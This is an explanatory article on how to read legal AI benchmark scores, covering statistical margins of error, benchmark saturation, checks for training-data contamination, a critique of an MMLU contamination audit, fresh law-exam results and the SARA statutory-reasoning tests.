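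The three general-purpose models in the study gave 52 wrong answers, and the grader flagged 49 of them as confidently wrong. Someone reviewing the models' work therefore could not have treated a confident tone as a sign that an answer was right.

### How much of a score is chance

For a fair sample of questions, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions.

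If a model gets 80% of 200 questions right, the margin is 5.5 percentage points, so its true accuracy on such questions could plausibly be anywhere from 74.5% to 85.5%. With 20 questions, the margin is 17.5 points, which gives a range of 62.5% to 97.5%. The formula is rough for so few questions, and the Wilson interval, a better method, gives about 58% to 92%. A model that scores 16 out of 20 could therefore plausibly be wrong as often as two times in five or as rarely as one time in twelve.

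Scores on individual subjects have the same problem. GPT-4 scored 64.9% on torts, below the human average of 71%, but a 200-question MBE has only about 28 questions on each subject. The margin of error is about 18 points, so the result does not show that GPT-4 was worse than people at torts.

Martínez reports a range of 74.7% to 76.4% for GPT-4's multiple-choice score. The range is so narrow because he ran the same 200 questions 50 times, so it shows only that GPT-4 would score about the same on those questions again. For 200 new questions, the margin of error is still about six points, because repeating a test does not add questions. The Stanford study's 3,000 comparisons are likewise based on 40 questions.

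Even a perfect score has a margin of error. DescrybeLM's 200 correct answers out of 200 do not rule out a true error rate of 1.5%, or about one error in every 67 answers, because a system with that error rate would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 200 right.

When two systems answer the same questions, the fair comparison uses only the questions that one got right and the other got wrong. DescrybeLM and ChatGPT 5.2 differed in this way on 13 questions, and DescrybeLM was right on all of them. If the systems were equally good, the chance of that would be 1 in 8,192, the same as 13 heads in a row. Luck is therefore a poor explanation for DescrybeLM's lead, though prior exposure to the questions could still explain it. The three-question gap between ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro could easily be luck. *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of open-ended Chinese legal tasks, reports that its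 top three models are statistically indistinguishable, which is more accurate than ranking them first, second and third.

### What a nearly saturated test can still show

General-purpose models scored 88.5% to 93.5% on bar-style multiple-choice questions in Descrybe's test. Three years earlier, GPT-4 scored 75.7% on an NCBE practice exam of the same name. Descrybe tested models from late 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones, so the leading models of late 2026 probably score in the mid-90s or higher.

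At that level the test is nearly saturated, meaning the best models have little room to improve on it. The top models' scores are then close together, as they are on LegalBench, which is not a bar exam. In October 2026, Vals AI's *LegalBench* (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5 first with 88.56% and Gemini 3 Flash, a cheap model from December 2025, eleventh with 86.86%. Claude Fable 5 costs at least sixteen times as much per word but scores only 1.7 points higher. It also scores slightly higher than its successor, Claude Fable 5.1.

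A difference of one point can still matter a great deal in practice, because a model that is right 99% of the time makes half as many errors as one that is right 98% of the time. On 200 questions, though, that means two errors instead of four, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. A test would need roughly 2,300 questions per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

A saturated test is still useful for ruling models out. If a vendor's new version scores 80% where the old one scored 94%, something has gone wrong, and the buyer should find out what before using the new version. The test can also show that a cheap model is as good as an expensive one on this kind of question.

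The pattern of errors is informative even when the models' total scores are close. On 40 questions in Descrybe's test, at least one of the three general-purpose models was wrong, but all three were wrong on only one. Descrybe concludes that checking one model against another is an unreliable safeguard, because a disagreement does not show which answer is right. Its figures support that, since two or more models were right on 189 questions, and taking the majority answer would therefore have scored 94.5%, barely better than ChatGPT 5.2 alone. But when all three models agreed, they were wrong at most once in 161 questions. On this test's questions, disagreement was a good signal that a person should look up the law.

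A buyer needs a harder test to compare the strongest models. In *Harvey on GPT 5.5, Clio vs the Status Quo, Legal Innovators +* (2026), Artificial Lawyer reported that Claude Opus 4.7 improved on Opus 4.6 by only 0.7% on Harvey's older benchmark, and asked whether progress was slowing down. On Harvey's newer, harder benchmark, a model passes a task only if its work meets every requirement set by experts. Opus 4.6 passed 4.2% of these tasks and Opus 4.7 passed 7.1%.

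## Testing whether the model has already seen the questions

Descrybe acknowledged that any of the systems in its test might have been trained on the same 200 practice questions. Almost anyone who tests a commercial model on published questions has this problem, because developers seldom disclose their full training data. Outsiders have to look for indirect signs of contamination, all of which can mislead.

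### How exam questions enter training data

Developers collect much of their training text by copying web pages automatically. Reddy and Karmakar describe four ways test questions get into training data. The copying program may pick up the published benchmark file, or it may pick up blog posts, teaching materials and worked solutions that discuss the questions. The smaller datasets that developers use for later training may contain similar questions and answers. A developer may also add test questions on purpose to raise a score.

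Keeping a benchmark off the open web gives only limited protection against contamination. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) notes that people quickly copy new benchmarks into repositories, forums and derived datasets, and that even access-controlled questions can reach a model indirectly, for instance when it is trained on another model's output.

Developers can also train a model on benchmark questions by mistake. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3, which its developers publish. They found word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of a logic-puzzle benchmark that the Olmo team had cited as evidence of the model's ability. The team has since fixed the error. Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic could run the same search on the training data for GPT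 or Claude.

A copied question helps a model more if the page also includes the answer, which the model could memorise. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) shows two MMLU questions that appeared in pages matched to the training data of Meta's Llama models. One page had nearly the whole question with its answer. The other had the question but neither the options nor the answer.

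A model can also forget test questions it was trained on. In experiments with small models, *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) found that even twelve repetitions of a question could stop making a significant difference after enough further training. Questions seen late in training had more effect than those seen early. So even proof that a question was in the training data would not show that it raised the score. However, larger models memorise more, so these results may understate the effect of contamination in the models lawyers use.

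### Why deleting exact copies is not enough

Developers try to remove test questions by searching the training data for matching text. OpenAI's filters looked for 13 matching words in a row for GPT-3 and 50 matching characters in a row for GPT-4. Suppose a test question contains the sentence "The seller refused to deliver the goods because the buyer had not paid the deposit." A revision website might have "Since no deposit had arrived from the buyer, the seller would not hand over the goods." Both filters would miss the paraphrase, although anyone who had studied it would recognise the test question.

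In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) trained Llama 2 13B, a small model, on reworded MMLU questions that a matching-text filter could not detect. Its MMLU score rose from 54.8% to 85.9%. Training on Chinese translations of the questions instead raised it to 80.9%. These are extreme cases, because the model went through the reworded test 16 times, and they don't show how much real models have gained.

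Spiesberger and colleagues tested more realistic conditions. They applied filters that several developers have described to reworded duplicates of coding problems from Olmo's training data, and the best single filter removed 6.5% of the duplicates. They also estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training items were duplicates of this kind, and trained three models on data with that proportion of reworded items from a reasoning benchmark. Scores on that benchmark rose by 10 to 11 percentage points, even on questions whose duplicates were not in the training data. In their other experiments, training on duplicates mostly did not improve scores on related benchmarks, so the models had become better at one test without improving much at the underlying skill.

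Nobody has shown the same effect for bar exams, but it is plausible because bar questions test a limited set of rules in recurring patterns. A model trained on thousands of commercial practice questions may have learned how examiners write wrong options, which would not help it advise a client. But human candidates also learn some law from practice questions, so not everything a model gains from them should be treated as cheating.

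### Three checks on a sample question

Here is an invented question: "Under the Statute of Frauds, which of these oral contracts is generally unenforceable? (A) A contract to paint a barn next week. (B) A contract to sell a farm. (C) A contract to repair a watch for $40. (D) A contract to walk a dog tomorrow." The Statute of Frauds requires written evidence of certain contracts, including sales of land, so the answer is B.

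One check is to search the web for the question. Reddy and Karmakar's version works as follows:

1. Enter the first 150 characters of the question in a search engine and collect the extracts shown for the top five results.
2. Divide the question into runs of eight consecutive words. The sample question, without its options, has 13 words and therefore six such runs (words 1 to 8, 2 to 9 and so on).
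3. Count how many of the runs appear in the extracts. If a revision website has the first ten words, three of the six runs match, or 50%.
4. Flag the question if more than 30% of the runs match and the text of the correct answer, "A contract to sell a farm", also appears.

A match shows that the question is public, but not that a particular model trained on the page or memorized it. Finding no match also proves little, because the search engine may miss the page, and a reworded copy may share no eight-word sequence with the original.

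The second check tests the model itself for memorized questions. Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Data Contamination in Modern Benchmarks for Large Language Models*, hid one wrong option and asked the model to fill it in. For the sample question, the tester would blank out option C, tell the model that B is correct, and ask for the missing text. A lawyer who had never seen the question could work out that B is right, but not that C was about a $40 watch repair. A model that reproduces those words has very probably seen the question.

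Some wrong options are easy to guess, though. Yang and colleagues quote an MMLU question with the options "True, True", "False, False", "True, False" and "False, True". Anyone who sees three can supply the fourth. Deng and colleagues removed questions with true-or-false, yes-or-no or very similar options before testing. GPT-4 still restored 57% of the hidden MMLU options exactly, and ChatGPT restored 52%. When the researchers trained ChatGPT on the MMLU test, its rate rose to nearly 100%, so the check can detect heavy contamination. They still consider the check less reliable than searching the training data.

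To interpret a restoration rate, a tester needs to know how often the model restores options in questions it cannot have seen. Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, ran the check on newly generated finance and machine-learning questions. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro guessed a small percentage of the hidden options in these questions and a far larger percentage in older public benchmarks. The difference between the two rates is better evidence of memory than either rate alone. *Reasoners or Translators?* (2026) uses a related check on a tax-law benchmark, asking models to pick the original wording from several versions.

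Testers sometimes hide a word of the question instead, but this gives weaker evidence. The longest word in the sample question, for example, is "unenforceable", and a model that knows contract law could supply it without having seen the question.

The third check is to reword the question and see whether the model still gets it right. A paraphrase might be "Which of the following spoken agreements would a court usually refuse to enforce because of the Statute of Frauds?" An indirect version would describe the statute without naming it: "A rule derived from an English act of 1677 requires written evidence of certain agreements. Which of these spoken agreements would a court usually refuse to enforce under it?" If accuracy falls, the model may have been relying on the original wording.

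The score may also have fallen because the question changed. The indirect version is harder because the model must identify the statute, but it also helps the model by revealing what the statute requires. In law, a near-synonym can change the answer. If the rewording said "informal agreement" instead of "spoken agreement", it would include an exchange of signed letters, which might satisfy the statute. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, Navarro Carranza (2025) found that two small models did worse on reworded science questions, and attributed the drop to memorisation or sensitivity to phrasing, two causes that the check cannot distinguish.

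A steady score after rewording does not prove that a model has not seen the test, because the model can keep most of what it gained from contamination. For *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) wrote new four-option coding tasks whose questions gave no clue to the right answer. Singh trained one copy of each model on the answers to half of the tasks and a second copy on the answers to the other half. Accuracy was 3.2 to 10.7 points higher on tasks whose answers the copy had seen, and the advantage was almost the same after paraphrasing, at 3.2 to 10.3 points.

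Shuffling the answer options is a simpler check, but it detects only a model that has memorised the letter of the right answer. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* reports that shuffling made no meaningful difference to how eight models performed on the US law school admission test. The models could still have learned the content of the answers, because the test's owner had already published that exam.

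### The March 2026 audit of MMLU

Reddy and Karmakar applied all three checks to MMLU. They tested six models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek's R1 and V3, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B.

The researchers drew nine questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, 513 in all, for the web search and the restoration check. The web search flagged 13.8% of them. The rate was highest in science and technology subjects, at 18.1%, and 12.7% in professional subjects. In the restoration check, each model tried to fill in a hidden wrong option and, separately, a hidden word from the question. The researchers flagged a question if the model's version of the option shared at least half of the original's words or if the model supplied the hidden word exactly. On average, this check flagged 72.5% of the questions.

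The rewording check used about 17 other questions from each of six subjects, including professional law. GPT-4o wrote a paraphrase and an indirect version of each question. Average accuracy on the law questions fell from 63.5% on the originals to 43.7% on the indirect versions. It fell equally far on the ethics questions, but by only 2.1 points on the history questions.

The results by model were:

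| Model | Original questions | Paraphrased | Indirect | Wrong option restored exactly | Hidden word restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.8% | 67.7% | 59.4% | 15.6% | 62.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.9% | 46.9% | 49.0% | 15.0% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.2% | 33.3% | 26.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.7% | 57.3% | 61.5% | 19.9% | 60.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 77.1% | 63.5% | 62.5% | 13.1% | 54.3% |
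| Qwen3-235B | 83.3% | 69.8% | 68.8% | 21.4% | 57.8% |
| Average | 61.5% | 56.4% | 54.5% | 14.2% | 47.4% |

Reddy and Karmakar conclude that models have memorised the vast majority of the sampled questions, and that much of their performance on law questions comes from familiar phrasing. These findings are weaker than they look, though someone challenging a vendor's benchmark score might well cite them.

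### What the audit supports

The 72.5% figure is not the share of questions that the models had memorised, because a model can use the rest of a sentence to guess a hidden word in a question it has never seen. Reddy and Karmakar compare the figure with random guessing, which finds a hidden word about 0.002% of the time. They did not use new questions to measure how often models guess correctly from context. Deng and colleagues removed easily guessed options, but Reddy and Karmakar do not report doing so. The strongest sign of memory is restoring a wrong option exactly, which the models did 14.2% of the time on average, though some of those options may have been guessable too.

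The audit also gives an "estimated performance gain" from contamination of about four points. Reddy and Karmakar calculated this figure, rather than measuring it, by multiplying average accuracy (0.74) by the share of questions flagged in the web search (0.138) and by a fixed factor of 0.4.

The law result comes from very few questions. The paper gives about 17 per subject, but its percentages fit 16. Together, the six models got 61 of 96 answers right on the original questions and 42 of 96 on the indirect versions. These answers are not independent, because a question that is hard for one model is often hard for the others. The margin of error on each accuracy figure is therefore somewhere between about 10 points, which would apply if all 96 answers were independent, and about 24 points, which would apply if the models always succeeded and failed together, leaving in effect only 16 answers.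 Using the same questions before and after rewording makes the comparison more precise, but only results for each question would show by how much.

A few bad rewordings could have produced most of the drop. The six models together lost 19 correct answers in law. If GPT-4o's rewording had accidentally changed which answer was correct on three questions that all six models originally got right, that would account for 18 of the 19. Reddy and Karmakar do not report that a lawyer checked the rewordings. They also did not test human candidates on both versions, which would have shown whether the indirect questions were harder.

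They argue that law accuracy fell so far because law questions were among the most contaminated. Their web search doesn't support this. Professional law is not on their list of the 15 most contaminated subjects. The lowest subjects on that list had two of nine questions flagged, so professional law can have had no more than two. College computer science and moral scenarios, the other two subjects they call highly contaminated in the rewording test, are also missing from the list. The law questions may still be contaminated, because they often contain a long paragraph of facts, and short search extracts may not reproduce 30% of it even when the full page does.

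The averages are inconsistent too. Average accuracy falls by 7.0 points between the original and indirect questions in the table by model, but by 11.5 points in the table by subject, although both tables should summarise the same answers. The average for the indirect questions is 54.5% in both tables, but the average for the original questions is 61.5% in the table by model and 66.0% in the table by subject.

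The mismatch between the subject table and the model table probably comes from the original scores for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Those two scores, 58.8% and 52.9%, are the only accuracy figures in the model table that don't correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 96. If the subject table is right, the two models together answered 133 of 192 original questions correctly, or 69%, rather than the 56% that the model table implies.

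This matters because GPT-4o is the only model with a reasonable score that seems to have improved when the questions were paraphrased, from 58.8% to 67.7%. The improvement is probably an error in the table, because if the total of 133 is right, GPT-4o can have improved only if GPT-4o-mini, the smaller model, beat it on the original questions. A real improvement would count against the idea that models depend on familiar wording, or would suggest that GPT-4o found its own paraphrases easier.

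DeepSeek-R1's results look like a technical fault. It scored 29.2% on four-option questions, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, and never restored a hidden option or word exactly in more than a thousand attempts. Yet it had the highest rate of partial matches, at 76.6%. Reddy and Karmakar take this as a sign that R1 stored the ideas in MMLU without the wording. A simpler explanation is that R1 writes out long reasoning before it answers, so a marking program designed for short replies could have missed the final answer while finding many of the hidden option's words in the reasoning. Reading a sample of R1's replies would show which explanation is right.

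Some of the audit's findings survive these criticisms. Many MMLU questions are on the web with their answers, and five of the six models restored between 13% and 21% of wrong options word for word, which is hard to explain by guessing alone. Three of them also did 10 to 14 points worse on paraphrased questions. These findings are a good reason to distrust a small lead on MMLU, but they don't measure how much contamination raised any model's law score, so a lawyer who cites the 19.8-point drop as the share of legal ability that comes from memory would be overstating the evidence.

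Replacing the whole test is another way to look for contamination. *MMLU-CF* (2024) introduces a substitute for MMLU designed to avoid leaked questions, and reports scores well below the 88.0% achieved on the original. The new questions were also selected by difficulty, so the lower scores may partly reflect a harder test.

### Exams written after training ended

The best evidence comes from questions that did not exist when the model was trained. GPT-4's bar exam was partly such a test. The exam's written questions dated from July 2022, and Deng and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement that GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021. If so, GPT-4 could not have seen those questions in training.

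The o3 study was a stronger test because law professors at the University of Maryland used their final exams from spring 2025. *AI Gets Its First Law School A+s (And An A In Tax)* (TaxProf Blog, 2025) reports that o3 lacked information about *Loper Bright*, a Supreme Court decision from June 2024. The model is therefore unlikely to have been trained on exams written in 2025, yet it got no grade below B. *AI Is Crushing Law School Exams* (Brown, 2025) reports that o3's best grades were in constitutional law, property and the legal profession.

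These exams may not have been entirely new. Professors sometimes reuse a set of facts from an earlier year, and even a new question may resemble many old ones. Deng and colleagues similarly note that a benchmark published after OpenAI's cut-off date took much of its material from older public sources such as Wikipedia. But a model that only remembered old answers would struggle to fit them to new facts in eight courses.

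The grades are also uncertain. The professors planned to have the registrar mix AI answers in with students' answers next time so they could grade "truly blindly", which suggests that their 2025 grading was not fully blind. Law professors also disagree about what grade an essay deserves. According to *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, when 17 US professors graded the same essays without a marking guide, the agreement between one professor and the others was only 0.58, where 1 would be perfect. An A- in one course and a B+ in another may therefore not reflect a real difference. Eight grades of B or better are still strong evidence that o3 could answer new exam questions well.

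The professors repeated the experiment in spring 2026 with GPT-5.5, which was then OpenAI's latest model. TaxProf Blog's *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026) reports two A+s, a B+ and five other grades in the A range. The professors concluded that GPT-5.5 had not noticeably outperformed o3 and had arguably done worse, once they allowed for the known causes of o3's two lowest grades. ABA Journal reported this apparent plateau under the headline *Is AI getting better at law school exams?*

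The plateau is weak evidence about contamination, and the professors say it may be noise in a small sample. Eight grades are too few to show a modest improvement, especially when a model already gets several A+s and cannot score higher on those exams. The more relevant result is that a model did well in a second round of final exams. If o3's grades had depended on a few chance resemblances to old questions, GPT-5.5 would probably have done much worse a year later.

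Multiple-choice results on new exams are more mixed. In Karp and colleagues' Polish test, GPT-4.1 scored 88.4% on past papers and 74% on the new exam. Contamination could explain part of the drop, but so could chance and the way the developers chose their setup.

*LegalScore* (2025) compares models on ten successive Brazilian bar exams. If the models relied mainly on memory of published questions, they should score lower on the most recent exams, which have had less time to spread online. GPT-4o averaged 65.4 correct answers on the first five exams and 67.4 on the last five. Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 63.4 to 58.8, while Claude Sonnet 3.5 barely changed. The lack of a general decline is weak evidence against memorization, because the exams may differ in difficulty and a model may have trained on the later ones as well.

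Anyone who relies on a "fresh" exam should ask when the examiners first used the questions and when the model's training ended, including any later updates. They should also ask whether the examiners reused old material and whether the model could search the web during the test, since the answers to even a recent exam may already be online. Questions also lose their value once they are published, so Yang and colleagues call for new exams that testers use only once.

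### How much of a score familiarity explains

A tester can estimate the effect of familiarity by comparing a model's accuracy on public questions with its accuracy on new ones of equal difficulty. Reddy and Karmakar recommend at least 100 to 200 new questions per field, written after the model's training ended and tried out on people first. Suppose human candidates average 68% on both a public set and a new set of 200 questions each, while a model scores 92% on the public set and 84% on the new one. Familiarity then added an estimated 8 points, with a margin of error of about 6, so the true effect could be anywhere from 2 to 14 points. A buyer should rely on the model's 84% score on the new questions.

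No one has published such a comparison for the leading models on US bar questions. In the controlled experiments by Singh and by Spiesberger and colleagues, contamination typically added 3 to 11 points, though neither tested law. An effect of that size could easily reverse the order of two models a few points apart on a public legal benchmark, or turn a narrow fail into a pass.

Memorisation could not explain a strong result on exams that the model had never seen. The Maryland grades show that by 2025 models could write good answers to new law exam questions. A judge who hears that a chatbot passed the bar exam "only because it memorised the answers" should therefore be as sceptical of that claim as of the vendor's.

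Even a new exam question usually tests an old rule. The model may have been trained on thousands of explanations of that rule, and o3's mistake about *Chevron* shows that a model can go wrong when the law has changed and those explanations are out of date. To test whether a model can work from the words of a statute instead of from what others have written about it, the statute itself must be new.

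## Testing whether the model can apply a statute it has not seen

A tester can make a statute new by inventing one or by changing a number in a real one. This invented tax provision shows why one changed number can be enough:

"Section 12. (a) A resident pays tax of 10% on income above $20,000. (b) For a resident who supports a child at home, the tax applies only to income above $30,000. (c) Subsection (b) does not apply to a resident whose income is more than $60,000."

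Noor earns $58,000 and supports her nine-year-old daughter at home. Her income is within the limit in (c), so (b) applies. She owes 10% of the $28,000 she earns above $30,000, which is $2,800.

Suppose the legislature lowers the limit in (c) to $50,000 and changes nothing else. Noor's income is over the new limit, so she loses the benefit of (b), and (a) applies. She owes 10% of $38,000, or $3,800.

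A model could give the first answer because its training data included a worked solution. The training data could also contain so much commentary on the old section that the model applies the $60,000 limit even when the prompt contains the new text. Either way, it would answer "$2,800" to the second question too. To reach $3,800, it has to apply the amended section as written, which is what a client needs in the year after an amendment.

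### SARA and the first made-up statutes

The best-known test of statutory reasoning is SARA, the StAtutory Reasoning Assessment. Holzenberger, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme introduced it in *A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering* (2020). They took nine sections of the US tax code, on matters such as marriage, dependents and deductions, and simplified them so that no section referred to anything outside the set. They then wrote 376 short cases. In 276 of them, the model must decide whether a statement about the case is true under the statute, and in the other 100 it must calculate how much tax someone owes.

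SARA simplifies the law, and the law has since changed, so its answers do not match those under the current tax code. A high SARA score is therefore evidence of how well a model reads rules, but doesn't show that it can work out a real tax bill correctly.

Holzenberger and colleagues also translated the statutes and cases by hand into Prolog, a programming language for logical rules, and the resulting program answered every question correctly. The language models of 2020 did no better than guessing on the yes-or-no questions. They did about as well without the statute, so they were evidently not using it.

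Three years later, the same researchers tested GPT-3 in *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2023). With the statute in the prompt, GPT-3 answered at best 71% of SARA's yes-or-no test questions correctly. It also had some memory of the real tax code. Given the text of SARA's nine sections, it named the correct section number for eight. But when asked about a family relationship without the text, it cited the wrong paragraph and misquoted it.

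To ensure that GPT-3 could not answer from memory, the researchers generated statutes from nonsense words. One statute defined a "rolang" as any "soultratessly" or any "parkinse", and then defined each of those terms using two more invented words. Under subsection (c), a "portle" counted as a "parkinse". The researchers asked GPT-3 whether subsection (b), which defined "soultratessly", applied to Alexis, who was a portle. GPT-3 wrongly answered that it did.

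GPT-3 got 78% of such questions right on the simplest statutes. After two worked examples, it got 100% on those and 81% on statutes with more branches and levels. In 2,204 of its 2,272 errors on the nonsense-word statutes, it found that a provision applied when it did not. GPT-3 is long obsolete, but the method is still useful because a model cannot have memorised statutes invented for the test.

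SARA has been online since 2020, and LegalBench includes it, as Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) note in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*. Newer models have had years to learn its questions.

### A quiz to detect memorised cases

In May 2026, Parisa Kordjamshidi and colleagues tried to measure how much of that learning had taken place. Their study, *Reasoners or Translators?*, starts with a two-round quiz.

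In the first round, the model has to pick the option that exactly matches a SARA case. Four options are reworded versions of the case, with small changes such as "during 2015" for "for 2015", so the correct answer is always the fifth option, "None of the provided options". This round shows which letters the model tends to pick regardless of the options' content.

In the second round, the researchers replace one reworded version with the original. They put it at a letter that the model picked less often than chance in the first round, so that habit is unlikely to help. They then calculate Cohen's kappa, which corrects a score for lucky hits:

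κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of second-round questions in which the model picks the original, and pₑ is how often it picked the same letter in the first round. If a model finds the original at letter C 70% of the time and picked C 10% of the time in the first round, κ is (0.70 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10), or about 0.67. A κ of 0 means the model did no better than its first-round rate of picking that letter would predict, and a κ of 1 means it found every original.

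The reported "contamination" range, from the lowest to the highest κ across letters, is 24.5–29% for GPT-4o, 30.8–37% for GPT-4.1, 46.9–57% for GPT-5.1 and 90.5–92% for Gemini 3 Pro.

These figures are not the share of SARA that each model has memorised, because a model can sometimes identify the original without having seen it. Each reworded version changes the original in a few places, and these places mostly differ between versions, so the original tends to resemble the other options more than they resemble one another. A model that compares the options carefully could pick the original for that reason. Kappa does not correct for this, because the first round does not include the original.

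Careful comparison seems to help. GPT-5.2 scored 63.7–67% at its low reasoning setting and 67.1–73% at medium. The training data was presumably the same at both settings, so the difference must come from how the model worked on the quiz, or from chance. Even so, a score above 90% is hard to explain without some exposure to SARA. Running the quiz on unpublished cases in SARA's style would show how high a model can score without memory of the text.

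### Changing the facts and the rules

The second part of the study is a set of new test versions called SARA+. GPT-5.2 helped to generate them, and the researchers checked the new rules and a sample of the new cases by hand. They made four kinds of change:

- **Facts:** they changed the figures in a case, such as a salary, by up to 30%.
- **Rules:** they changed numbers and dates in the statute and left the case as it was, as in Noor's second problem.
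- **Both:** they combined the new figures with the new statute.
- **Wording:** they paraphrased cases that need no arithmetic, leaving the answer unchanged.

The models received the full statute and an instruction to follow it even where it differed from what they had learned in training. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for seven of the twelve models and the average for all twelve. "Yes/no" covers only yes-or-no questions that need arithmetic, and an amount counts as correct only if it matches exactly.

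| Model | Yes/no: original | New facts | New rules | Both | Amount: original | New facts | New rules | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99 | 86 | 84 | 75 | 81 | 74 | 75 | 73 |
| GPT-5 | 98 | 85 | 85 | 73 | 80 | 76 | 77 | 74 |
| GPT-5.1 | 97 | 85 | 84 | 73 | 82 | 72 | 77 | 66 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98 | 84 | 85 | 82 | 70 | 61 | 66 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 95 | 83 | 84 | 85 | 49 | 51 | 30 | 34 |
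| GPT-4.1 | 80 | 82 | 81 | 84 | 42 | 38 | 49 | 32 |
| GPT-4o | 80 | 80 | 81 | 80 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 15 |
| Average of all twelve | 93 | 83 | 83 | 78 | 58 | 53 | 56 | 50 |

When both the facts and the rules changed, Gemini 3 Pro fell from 99% to 75% on the yes-or-no questions, and GPT-5.1 fell from 82% to 66% on exact amounts. With about 100 questions in each version, the margins of error on those drops are roughly 9 and 12 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain either drop.

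Paraphrasing barely changed average accuracy on the questions without arithmetic, which was 88.8% before and 88.2% after. In the audit of MMLU, by contrast, indirect wording coincided with a 20-point drop in accuracy on law questions, though on very few questions.

Kordjamshidi and colleagues conclude that contamination has substantially inflated the models' reported performance. They point out that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which had the lowest quiz scores, lost little on the yes-or-no questions.

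### Does the drop show memorisation?

The drop has other possible causes, and the yes-or-no questions are the harder results to interpret.

For the versions with new facts, the researchers made false statements by raising or lowering the correct tax by about 1% to 5%. If Noor owes $3,800, a false statement might give her tax as $3,870. A model with a rough idea of the answer could reject $2,800 or $6,000 but might accept $3,870. If SARA's original false statements were further from the truth, the new questions were harder for reasons unrelated to memory.

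That cannot explain the whole drop, because accuracy fell just as far in the version that changed only the rules and kept the original statements. But that version may contain more false statements than the original, because changing a rule can make a true amount false but rarely makes a false amount true. For example, "Noor owes $2,800" was true under the old limit and is false under the new one. The study does not report the new balance of true and false statements, so readers cannot tell what a model would score by answering "no" every time.

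All nine reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, also had suspiciously similar scores, ranging from 83% to 86% with new facts and from 83% to 85% with new rules. Their quiz scores varied far more, so if memory had raised their original scores, the models that remembered more should have fallen further. A shared score near 85% could mean that about 15% of the questions were too hard for all of them, or that the answer key was wrong on those questions. Reading the questions that most models missed would show which explanation is right.

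When facts and rules both changed, GPT-4.1 scored higher than Gemini 3 Pro on yes-or-no questions, 84% to 75%, but much lower on exact amounts, 32% to 73%. GPT-4o calculated the right tax only 15% of the time but scored 80% on yes-or-no questions whose false amounts were supposed to be within 5% of the true ones. A model that rarely calculates the tax correctly should struggle to spot an error that small. High yes-or-no scores seem to depend on something other than tax calculation, perhaps a habit of answering "no".

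Exact amounts are better evidence because they depend on neither false statements nor the balance of answers. The losses here were smaller. The version with new rules is the most revealing because it changes only the statute and repeats, word for word, a case the model might have memorised. A model that relied on memory should get these questions wrong, but average accuracy fell only from 58% to 56%. Claude Opus 4 was the exception, with its accuracy falling from 49% to 30%.

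The models with the highest quiz scores also did not lose the most points on exact amounts. Across the nine models with both a quiz score and SARA+ results, the correlation between the lower quiz score and the points lost when facts and rules both changed is about 0.8 for yes-or-no questions but only about 0.2 for exact amounts.

Even the stronger correlation would not prove that memory raised the original scores. Newer models tend to have seen more of the web, and they are also better at reasoning, so contamination and ability rise together. Gemini 3 Pro had both the highest quiz score and the highest original score on the yes-or-no questions, but one would expect this whether or not memory raised the original score. The researchers acknowledge that the correlation does not establish a cause.

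It would also help to compare each model's accuracy on the cases it recognised in the quiz with its accuracy on those it did not, and to examine the wrong amounts. If GPT-5.1 gave the old answer (such as "$2,800" for Noor) to many of the questions with new rules, memory would be the likely cause. If its wrong answers were scattered, arithmetic or misreading would be more likely.

A score on the published SARA questions overstates how well most of the models in the study handle altered ones. When both the facts and the rules changed, the average gap on exact amounts was nine points. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro still calculated the exact tax in nearly three-quarters of cases under a statute that had never existed before, so they cannot have memorised those answers.

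### Translating the case into a logic program

The study also tested a second method, in which the model rewrites the facts of the case as lines of Prolog and a program applies the statute to them. For Noor, the model might write `income(noor, 58000)` and `supports_at_home(noor, daughter)`. The program would then check the limit in (c) and calculate the tax.

Translation greatly helped weak models. GPT-4o's accuracy on SARA's original amounts rose from 10% to 82%, while Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 81% to 88%. When facts and rules both changed, the twelve models averaged 80% with translation and 50% with direct answers. Direct answers were better on the yes-or-no questions that need no arithmetic.

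The comparison gives translation an advantage, however, because the researchers supplied the statute already coded in Prolog by human experts. The model only had to describe the facts in the right format, not interpret the law. The researchers also produced the answers to the changed questions by running the same coded rules. If the coder had mistyped Noor's $60,000 limit as $50,000, both the answer key and the translation method would give her tax as $3,800. A model that read the statute correctly would answer $2,800 and be marked wrong.

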